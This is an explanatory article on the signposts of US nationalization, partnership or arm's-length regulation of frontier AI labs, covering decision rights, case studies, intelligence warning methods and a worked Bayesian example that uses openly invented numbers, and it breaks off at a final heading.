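# Signposts of nationalization, partnership or arm's-length regulation for AI labs

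## AI labs, governments and why control is in question

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all American or American-owned. Their models write software, assist scientists and find security holes in computer networks, and US officials increasingly treat them as a national security matter.

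The United States has not decided who will control AI labs' work once AI reaches or nears human-level ability across most jobs. The government could take the final say over what the labs train and hold working models of its own, which amounts to nationalization even if private shareholders still own the companies. It could leave the labs private and share major decisions with them as a partner. Or it could regulate them at arm's length, as it does most industries, by setting general rules and enforcing them through agencies and courts.

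### What a frontier lab makes

A lab's main product is a model, a program that can do many kinds of task. Developers build it by feeding examples to a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units, rather than by writing out its behavior line by line. Whenever the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. By the end of training, the weights hold what the model has learned. In 2024, RAND, a US research organization, published a long study of how to protect weights, on the grounds that they encode a model's core capabilities.

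A training run is the long computation that produces the weights. Its first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using worked examples and rewards for good outputs, and build it into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model used in the product ChatGPT. "Compute" means the chips and data centers that do this work. Models also need compute after training, because every answer takes computation, and models that reason through a problem in steps use much more. By the end of 2025, the data, staff and compute for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why there are so few frontier labs. Several of these labs say they are trying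 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Most frontier labs keep their weights on servers they own or rent, and sell access. Customers send requests and receive answers but never get the model itself, so the lab can monitor use, refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can avoid these controls by running the model privately. They can also remove its safeguards and train it further for their own purposes. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, as "open-weight" models, and cannot recall them afterward. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on one attempt to make such releases safer, in which developers of open-weight protein models had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training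 by whoever downloads the model might undo its effect.

A government that buys access to a model is a customer the lab can refuse, but one that holds the weights can use the model without the lab's permission.

Weights become outdated, though, as labs find better ways to train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, is about this know-how: the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. A lab can keep its weights on a guarded server, but its know-how is spread across code, chat messages and researchers' memories. Competitors also catch up quickly. AISI found in mid-2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers,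 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that seized a lab's weights but lost its researchers might therefore stay ahead of open-weight models for perhaps half a year. To keep control for longer, it would also have to control the researchers, the compute and future training runs.

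### Why states take an interest

Cyber capability is the most immediate and best-measured reason that control is in question. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from its hardest test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

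OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not previously seen in its test networks.

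The conditions favored the attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results therefore do not describe what a member of the public can do with the product. The pace of change is still fast, since the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

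AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Intelligence agencies do similar work in their offensive operations, so they have reason to want the capability and to worry about who else has it.

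Real-world attacks have been less exotic. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Three months later there had been no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November, however, the UK's NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This weakens the case for containing the danger by controlling a few American labs, because much of the harm so far comes from models that no lab can switch off.

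The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, but they worry officials because one successful attack could be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. It is still hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hold novices back. Given that uncertainty, a government has reason to want to run its own tests before a model goes on sale, and to have a say in what happens if the results are bad.

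Military use gives governments another reason to seek control over AI labs. Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems before it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on their use. In June, the press reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists military dependence as one of four developments that could push Washington toward tighter control. A commander who relies on a model for cyber operations or logistics cannot accept that the vendor might withdraw it, and will ask for guaranteed access and the power to override the vendor's rules.

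Rivalry with China strengthens all of these motives. If American officials believe that a Chinese lab is about to pull ahead, they have a reason to direct where chips, electricity and talent go at home, and to stop American models from leaking abroad. These moves look hostile to Beijing, and the Cairo Review warns that Chinese officials may come to see US labs as part of a national security project and tie their own labs more closely to the state in response. The Chinese government can already shape what its labs do without owning them, through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of compute, so it has less need for a formal takeover.

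Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the infrastructure behind it. A government has an interest in an industry of that size, but the size also makes a takeover expensive. The labs are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and the software of thousands of other businesses, and seizing one would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that courts could take years to answer. The labs also need the government's help with chips, power, building permits and access to foreign markets, so officials who can grant or delay those things have considerable influence over a lab before they pass any law about AI.

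### The US bodies and their legal tools

Authority over AI in the United States is scattered. Besides the president and the White House staff, these are the bodies that matter most:

- The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, runs the armed forces and buys AI for them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's own networks.
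- The Commerce Department oversees trade and industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the labs.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.
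- Congress writes the laws and approves the spending, and can give any of these bodies new powers or take old ones away.

An export license is the government's permission to send controlled hardware, software or technical data to a foreign country or person. A security clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that someone may see classified information. The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize and direct some private production for national defense.

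In 2023 President Biden used that last law to require the developers of powerful AI models to give the government their safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. The order demanded only information, and the labs still decided what to train and when to release it. But it put frontier models in a separate category of private products, which the government was entitled to know more about than usual.

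None of these tools establishes who decides whether a finished model is safe enough to release. The Cairo Review observes that officials, intelligence agencies, labs and cloud companies appear to have improvised a procedure when the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. A lab that rents its compute depends on its cloud provider as well as on the government, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly first brought the Fable 5 problem to officials' attention.

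### Why people look for early signs

If the United States moves toward government control of AI labs, it may never announce the decision. One analyst, writing in the Cairo Review, expects a gradual escalation that starts with reporting and testing, followed by conditions on the release of certain models, and then classified development work and government priority over chips and power. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if those measures fell short or a crisis intervened. A sudden shock could change this order. If the forecast is roughly right, each step will look like an ordinary contract or a modest reporting rule, and the overall direction will be clear only in hindsight.

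By then, many of the working arrangements between labs and the government would be hard to undo. Military units would have planned operations around particular models. Labs would have moved staff into secure buildings and reorganized their research so that fewer people know all of it. Officials might hold copies of model weights, and proving that every copy had been deleted would be difficult. A later president or Congress could change the law in a few months without changing these arrangements in practice.

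Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for a lab's research secrets. The top two call for measures such as isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, some of which may be impossible without government help. They advise any organization that might eventually need such protection to start planning the slowest measures now, even if it is years from using them. A lab that expects to work closely with the government has good reason to follow that advice, but one that expects to remain an ordinary regulated business may see the preparation as a waste of money and a needless loss of freedom. Preparing also makes a lab a much easier partner for an intelligence agency, because its staff are already vetted and its buildings secure.

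Legislators face a harder timing problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave a country exposed. AI cyber capability advanced from a weakly defended test network to a hardened one in eight months of 2026. A legislature that waits for an emergency will probably find officials already using whatever older powers they have, and will then have to decide whether to ratify those actions.

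Foreign governments also need notice. Allies that run hospitals or tax systems on American models would want to know if the US government was about to gain a say over access to them. Rivals would treat a government-run program differently from a group of competing companies. Barnett and Scher (2025) make the strongest version of this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and they favor an international halt to frontier development. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight, and they have seen no credible account of how today's light-touch approach could last. They also think a US national project would carry a high risk of war. Readers who doubt the extinction argument can still accept that countries would need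 monitoring and enforcement in place before they agreed to restrict AI development together, and that these take years to build.

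## Three end states: nationalization, partnership and arm's-length regulation

People mean different things by nationalizing AI labs. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, uses the word in its traditional sense and wants the state to expropriate the companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and several other policies as nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. Anyone forecasting nationalization has to choose a definition first, because it had already happened by July 2026 under Kalash's definition but may never happen under Ackerman's.

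Definitions of the three end states are more useful when based on decision rights than on ownership. A decision right is the authority to settle one question. Six decision rights cover most of what a government and a frontier lab could fight over: starting or stopping a training run, holding the weights, releasing the model, deciding what people may use it for, appointing the lab's managers, and taking the profits.

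An end state is a lasting division of control between the government and AI labs once AI reaches or nears human-level ability across most work, so an emergency order that lapses after a month does not create one. Under nationalization, the government has the final say over whether frontier training starts or stops, and holds a model it can deploy as it sees fit, whoever owns the company. If the government also takes ownership, that is formal nationalization. In a partnership, the labs stay private and decide what to train, but share other major decisions with the government through contracts, agreements or standing practice. Under arm's-length regulation, the government sets general rules, enforces them through regulators and courts, and otherwise deals with the labs as an ordinary customer.

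| Decision right | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or stop frontier training | Government | Lab | Lab, subject to any approval rules that apply to all labs |
| Hold the weights | Government has a copy it can run freely; the lab may keep one too | Lab; the government may run a copy on agreed terms | Lab; the government buys access |
| Release the model | Government for its own copy, and often for the lab's | Lab and government settle it together, often case by case | Lab, once it has met the general rules |
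| Decide permitted uses | Government for its own copy | Lab and government negotiate | Lab, within the law |
| Appoint managers | Government or shareholders | Shareholders, perhaps with a government seat on the board | Shareholders |
| Take profits | Government or shareholders | Mostly shareholders | Shareholders, after tax |

The rows on training and weights distinguish nationalization from the other two end states. Partnership and arm's-length regulation differ mainly on release and permitted uses. A partner government negotiates these with each lab, while a regulator sets rules that bind all labs. Managers and profits get the most political attention, but those rows help least in telling the end states apart.

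Labs openly defend some of these rights. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that, in an online Q&A, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would force it to give the Defense Department access to a hypothetical AGI. Mulligan said no, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys. The government would have to accept that answer under arm's-length regulation, but would probably try to renegotiate the terms in a partnership.

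Arm's-length rules can still be strict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes rules for training runs above a set amount of compute. Companies would first have to notify the government. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get a regulator's approval before starting, as the organizers of rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already must. Regulators could also hold back a model's release until it passed independent tests. This regulator could veto a training run, but it would have no model of its own to use. Belfield notes that the testers might need the weights themselves, which would bring the government closer to holding a model, if only for testing.

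### The two-part control test

This definition of nationalization follows *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 paper about a forecasting workshop. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led AI project at about one in three, on average. The organizers needed a yes-or-no question, so they set two conditions for a project to count as government-led. The government must decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and it must acquire the final model and so decide whether and how to deploy it.

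Formal authority over starting and stopping the training run is enough, even if a company's staff do all the work and officials do not choose the training data or adjust the settings. The company may keep a copy of the finished model, and some parts of the government may never get access to it. But the government must be free to deploy its own copy, and a power to regulate the company's deployment is not enough.

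The paper gives two hypothetical cases that fail. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run and can force a halt if the president is worried about safety or security. The president never intervenes, and the company trains and deploys its model. The government had authority over the training but did not acquire the model. In the second, the government has no role in training, but a law requires any company that trains a model with certain characteristics, such as military importance, to hand over a copy. The government gets the model without having had any say in whether the company should build it.

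The two arrangements could together pass the test. Congress might create an emergency stop in a safety law one year and require copies of some models in a defense law a few years later, and neither law would look like nationalization at the time.

Several kinds of project can meet both conditions. The government could coordinate a consortium of labs, build the model in its own laboratory, hire a willing contractor, compel a company by law, or move a private project into a government laboratory partway through. The paper uses "nationalization" only for the last of these, which is much narrower than the definition by decision rights. It counts a contractor as compelled only if officials used a legal instrument to force the original contract on it, so a company that signed under heavy informal pressure still counts as willing. The difference matters a great deal to the company, but the government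 gets the same control either way.

The test covers only the first system that makes AI research ten times faster, so it is an incomplete measure of lasting arrangements. A government that took the model after a lab finished it would fail the test, although three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after its creation. Such a seizure would become nationalization in the fuller sense once officials also controlled the next training run, which they would have good reason to want because weights go out of date quickly.

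### Soft nationalization and the staged path

A government could also increase its control over AI labs gradually, through many policy tools, without taking ownership. Cheng and Katzke proposed the term "soft nationalization" for this in 2024. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* notes that their analysis describes how control could grow but deliberately does not estimate how likely that is.

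Cheng and Katzke group the tools into thirteen sets and arrange each from mild to severe. Over a lab's management, for example, the government could begin with advisers, then create a joint committee, take voting seats on the board and finally appoint executives. Over training, it could move from reporting requirements to approval of large runs, then to licenses and finally a ban. They expect officials to combine tools as events seem to demand. In one of their scenarios, US intelligence learns in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. Washington responds with military development partnerships, compulsory clearances for key researchers, board seats and permits for advanced chips. The scenario doesn't specify whether officials can use the permits to block a particular training run or whether the partnerships give them a model they can run freely, and whether the response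 amounts to nationalization depends on both.

Cheng and Katzke doubt that the government would take full ownership. A takeover would be expensive and disruptive, policymakers would fear losing the benefits of private competition, and lesser measures could meet most security needs. These reasons are strongest while officials see AI as one more strategic industry. If officials came to believe that a lab was about to build something far more capable than any human, they would probably find the money and the legal arguments. Even then, ownership might add little to the control they already had. The government mostly cares about cyber operations, weapons and keeping the technology from China, and it can exercise control in those areas without also running a consumer chatbot business.

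The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay forecasts a gradual escalation through similar measures, with each stage affecting different decision rights. In the first stage, visibility, labs must report to officials but keep all their decision rights. Under conditional permission, the government can restrict the release of weights and limit risky capabilities to trusted users, so it shares in decisions about release and use. Under operational integration, it also directs some of the labs' capacity. By then officials may have their own models, and their control over capacity may determine which training runs happen. Only seizure, the last resort, changes who owns the company.

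Besides military dependence, the essay lists three developments that could speed up this progression: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. But a country can stop partway. US drug regulators have had visibility and conditional permission for decades, and drug companies are still private businesses that choose their own research. The essay also predicts that the United States will stop before seizure, with labs that look increasingly like defense companies.

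### Five hard cases

In December 1917, with wartime traffic clogging the network, President Wilson took control of most American railroads. Shareholders kept their stock, and the government paid compensation based on the companies' recent earnings. A new federal agency, the Railroad Administration, set rates and wages, pooled equipment and decided which freight moved first. The government had nationalized the railroads in practice, though not formally. It controlled whether the trains ran and what they carried, the nearest equivalent to controlling an AI lab's training runs and weights. This was not an end state, because the companies got their lines back in March 1920. An AI lab would be harder to give back in full, because the government could keep a copy of the weights.

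The Energy Department owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but a private-sector partner operates it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* still classes it as a government laboratory, along with the Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy both owns and runs. If the Energy Department decided which frontier models such a laboratory trained, and kept the results, that would be nationalization even if the scientists worked for a private employer.

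OODA Loop describes, and rejects, a proposal for a similar split in AI, in which the federal government would own the infrastructure and the private sector would operate it. The plan is modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime atomic bomb plants and laboratories after its creation in 1946. As owner of the data centers, the government would control training if it could refuse chips for a particular run and no others were available, but not if it rented out its chips and let the labs train whatever they liked.

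The US government might not need to own the chips to centralize frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, under which the president could compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of the supplies and facilities those contracts need. A government project could then use so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, and the Supreme Court's 1952 Youngstown ruling against a presidential seizure of steel mills gives some reason for doubt.

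Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from shareholder-owned defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The workshop paper cites Lockheed's fighter jets as an example of a government-led project carried out by a contractor, while the Cairo Review presents the defense industry as a model that stops short of nationalization. Both readings are reasonable, because a contractor can work in more than one way. The Pentagon decides whether a fighter program goes ahead, and it takes delivery of the aircraft. A lab that trained its frontier models only on those terms would pass the control test, whoever owned its shares. A lab that trains a model for the commercial market and then sells the Pentagon a classified version is in a partnership, because its next training run would go ahead even if the Pentagon objected.

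The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 raised the possibility of partial government control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Anthropic's Position Merits Support* records a warning from the policy analyst Dean Ball that using the Defense Production Act to strip the guardrails from Claude would be "quasi-nationalization". The "quasi" is apt because the government would have taken the right to decide permitted uses but left Anthropic to decide what to train.

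An investor-owned electric utility is subject to tighter economic rules than any AI lab. A state commission approves its prices and often its major investments, and the utility generally has to serve every customer in its territory. This is still arm's-length regulation because the commission works through published procedures, the utility can challenge the commission's decisions in court, and officials do not run the power plants for their own purposes.

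The distance between regulators and labs can shrink over time. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies. AI has only a handful of frontier labs, so its regulators would face the same pressure. If they began negotiating separate terms with each lab, arm's-length regulation would become a partnership without any change in the law.

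China is the hardest case to classify. A Cairo Review essay uses the term "state steering" for Beijing's influence over labs it does not own, and Chinese officials have reasons not to nationalize them. The labs depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and open research networks, and a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. The essay predicts that Beijing would try tighter licensing and compulsory government access before formal seizure, even in a crisis. It also found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in military work, whereas American models were already running on classified networks.

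Several leading Chinese labs publish their weights, so Beijing, like anyone else, can run those models however it likes. For these labs, the result of the control test therefore depends on who controls training. If a general ability to coerce companies counted as control, nearly every open-weight lab in China would count as nationalized. But the workshop paper requires official authority to decide when a training run starts and stops, and the essay describes influence over the labs rather than a standing power of that kind. On this evidence, as of mid-2026, China is closest to a partnership, though one that the labs would find very hard to leave.

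### Objections to the term "soft nationalization"

Many of the measures that Cheng and Katzke list are ordinary regulation, and "soft nationalization" arguably stretches an alarming word to cover them. Kalash counts subsidies and export controls, which would mean that the United States nationalized its farms and aircraft makers long ago. Writers also disagree on what "soft" means. The R Street Institute uses it for equity stakes and profit sharing, which it contrasts with generally applicable regulation. According to Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, the AI strategist Charles Jennings called in 2023 for nationalizing key parts of AI, but now wants expert review of powerful models before release, with companies still owning and selling them. His current proposal is a form of arm's-length regulation. Such a loose label could lead people to oppose a modest testing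 rule because they dislike state ownership.

The best defense of the term is that ownership and control do not always go together, so a definition based only on ownership will misjudge important cases. It would miss the wartime railroads, which the government ran without owning. It would also include General Motors after the bailouts of 2008–2009, when the government held most of the shares but left managers to run the business. A golden share can carry a veto over specified company decisions but give its holder almost no financial stake. By contrast, Fortune (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. The fund could have real influence over the companies, but the bill alone would not give the government a model to run.

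The objection to the term "soft nationalization" is right, but so is the defense's account of how control works. The term is useful as a name for a process, as long as nobody treats it as an end state. The process may stop at partnership or even reverse. A reporting rule that applies to every lab is regulation, even if it later proves to be an early step toward something else. An arrangement becomes nationalization only when the government controls training and has a model it can use freely.

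### Outcomes outside the three

These end states do not cover every possibility. Governments could ban frontier training altogether, as in the international halt that Barnett and Scher favor, so that neither the labs nor the state would be building more capable models. One workshop participant suggested that the US government could instead outlaw AGI research only in the private sector and hire the displaced researchers into its own laboratory. That would be nationalization, even though the government would not have bought any companies.

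Control could also move above the national level. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor each country's AI rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programs. Belfield also proposes a separate joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs. No single government would have the final say over those runs if the allies had a real vote, but if Washington could overrule them, the project would be close to US nationalization with foreign participants.

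Mixed systems are perhaps the most likely of these alternatives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes splitting the companies in two, with research under public management like that of the national laboratories and data centers run like local water or electricity utilities. The government could also take control of a lab that does classified work while leaving its competitors under general rules. A single label for the whole country would hide that difference, so it makes more sense to record who holds each decision right at each lab.

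## What makes an event a useful signpost

Another Pentagon contract with a frontier lab would hardly help to tell nationalization, partnership and arm's-length regulation apart. The Pentagon would sign the same contract as a partner, and it would probably sign something similar as an ordinary customer under arm's-length regulation. The contract would show that the military wants AI, which was already clear. People who expect the government to take over AI labs would still count it as a step toward nationalization, and they can find support of this kind almost every week.

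A signpost has to be more likely on the way to one end state than to another. Intelligence analysts call this property diagnosticity. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter in Richards Heuer's book for CIA analysts, gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause a fever.

The training firm Pherson Associates (2012) requires an indicator to be a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing indicated was really happening. Few events meet that standard when there are three end states to distinguish. For example, an event can be common under both nationalization and partnership but rare under arm's-length regulation. Seeing it makes arm's-length regulation less likely but leaves the relative likelihood of the other two roughly unchanged.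 Such an event is still useful, as long as nobody reports it as evidence of nationalization in particular.

### Bayes' rule with three end states

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. It needs a prior for each end state, which is its probability before the event, and a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the event if the country is heading for that end state. If E is the event and the vertical bar means "given", the rule for nationalization is:

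Pr(nationalization | E) = Pr(nationalization) × Pr(E | nationalization) ÷ Pr(E)

Pr(E) is the overall probability of the event, which we get by multiplying each end state's prior by its likelihood and adding the three results. The same formula gives the new probabilities of partnership and arm's-length regulation when each takes the place of nationalization.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer first gives nationalization a 10% chance, and partnership and arm's-length regulation 45% each. The government then buys a 10% non-voting stake in a frontier lab. Later, Congress passes a law that lets an agency order frontier training to stop or start.

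| | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Likelihood of the stake | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.06 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| **Probability after the stake** | **16%** | **60%** | **24%** |
| Likelihood of the law | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Previous probability × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| **Probability after the law** | **53%** | **39%** | **8%** |

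The three products for the stake add up to 0.375, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 16%, 60% and 24%. These then serve as the priors for the law.

The stake would probably make bigger headlines than the law, but it raises the probability of nationalization by only six points. It is 1.2 times as likely under nationalization as under partnership (0.6 versus 0.5), so it barely helps distinguish the two. Partnership gains most because the stake is 2.5 times as likely under partnership as under arm's-length regulation. The law is five times as likely under nationalization as under partnership, and it makes nationalization the most likely outcome.

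That conclusion depends heavily on the guess that the law's likelihood under partnership is 0.1. If it were 0.25, the final figures would be 33%, 62% and 5%, and partnership would still be well ahead. If observers publish their likelihoods, critics can see which one they disagree with.

The calculation also works when an event doesn't happen. If the government had bought no stake by the deadline, the probabilities would have moved from 10%, 45% and 45% to about 6%, 36% and 58%. A signpost needs a deadline because almost any event becomes likely given enough time. The three priors add up to 100%, so the illustration leaves out a ban on frontier training, an international project and any other outcome.

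### Counting the same evidence twice

If the government buys a stake in one lab and then a nearly identical stake in a second, the same likelihoods should not be applied again to the second purchase. Doing so would move nationalization from 16% to about 22%, partnership from 60% to about 68%, and arm's-length regulation from 24% to about 11%. Ten such purchases, counted this way from the original priors, would raise nationalization to 58%, even though none of them gave the government control of a training run or a copy of a model.

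It is a mistake to treat the second purchase as independent of the first, because the likelihoods of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 were for a government that had not yet bought into a lab. Once officials have found a legal route and survived the political fight, they may well repeat the deal whatever the eventual end state. The update should therefore use the probability of a second stake given the first. If those likelihoods were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the second purchase would move the figures only to about 16%, 62% and 22%.

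A single decision can be counted several times because the leak, the announcement, the signed agreement and the payment can each get their own headline. The safest course is to group events with a common cause and score the group once. Some repeated events do add new information. If a president from the other party took office and bought more stakes, the purchases would show that the policy did not depend on one administration.

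### From warning lists to conditional trees

Signposts for AI policy descend from Cold War lists of the signs of a coming attack, which US intelligence agencies began compiling in about 1948. The agencies based the lists on the basic needs of any army, such as moving supplies forward, on what they knew of Soviet doctrine, and on how the Soviet Union had behaved in earlier crises. They learned that a country preparing for war might take only a fraction of the listed steps, and that intelligence services would see fewer still. Anyone drawing up a list for AI has even less evidence to draw on, because no American government has yet taken over a frontier lab.

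Intelligence agencies once sorted warning signs by how long before an attack they should appear, but experience made them doubt the practice. The Soviet Union mobilized some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 as early as May and kept them ready until the invasion. Its preparations in Hungary in 1956 took only a few days. Some of the best evidence in the Czechoslovak case was available months early, which shows the danger in a widely held belief that the American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo describes in *Strategic Warning*. The belief is that evidence improves as an attack approaches and is clearest in the last hours or days.

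The National Indications Center, responsible for warning of an attack on the United States by the Soviet Union or its allies, had a list of 123 indicators. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tested whether experts could weigh such indicators against rival explanations. Five judges scored 28 of them against seven hypotheses, ranging from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A score of +2 meant strong support for a hypothesis, and −2 strong evidence against it.

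The judges agreed closely on many indicators. Some of their disagreements disappeared once they realized they had been reading the hypotheses differently, which is a good reason to define the end states before arguing about the evidence. Ramsey and Boerner then compared the hypotheses on eight of the indicators. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had very similar patterns of scores, while surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation each had a distinct one. The experiment could not show whether the scores were correct, because the judges were scoring possible events rather than real cases with known outcomes. Ramsey and Boerner also acknowledged that their judges had considered each indicator alone, although in practice some belong in pairs or clusters. Scoring related indicators separately can lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice.

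CIA authors were also experimenting with Bayes' rule. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick observed that evidence seldom settles a question in favor of one hypothesis and usually just makes some more probable and others less. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes later trials and acknowledges many limitations of the method. Its authors found one trial, on the Middle East, less satisfying than their other two studies.

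*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, describes a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, which requires little arithmetic. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and deletes items that fit them all equally well. The analyst then works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. Heuer considered this more reliable than looking for support, because almost any reasonable hypothesis has a long list of facts consistent with it. Finally, the analyst rechecks the few items that determine the answer and names future events that would change it.

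In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND (1993) brought signposts into long-range planning for the US Army. The end of the Cold War had made it hard to plan around a single forecast, so they started from the assumptions behind an existing plan and asked which might fail. They defined a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability.

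A good example of a signpost comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan relied on gas prices holding up, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners imagined that Soviet reforms might end the limit, and they listed people who could lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was a good signpost because it was specific and the planners had thought of it beforehand. A success story told afterward is still weak evidence that signposts work, since planners have little reason to publish the ones that led nowhere.

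More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative a signpost is before anyone knows the outcome. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled general forecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which earlier events would change their estimates and by how much. The answers form a tree in which each event raises or lowers the probability of extinction.

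The institute ranks events by their "value of information", which is how far a forecaster's estimate is expected to move on learning whether the event happened. An event that would move the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. For the invented example above, a simplified version of the measure is the average size of the change in the probability of nationalization, counting both the case where the event happens and the case where it doesn't. Under the original priors, the stake has a 37.5% chance of happening and an average effect of 4.5 percentage points. The law has only about a 12% chance but an average effect of 7.7 points, so it is the better choice if there is time to watch only one.

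### What the experiments found

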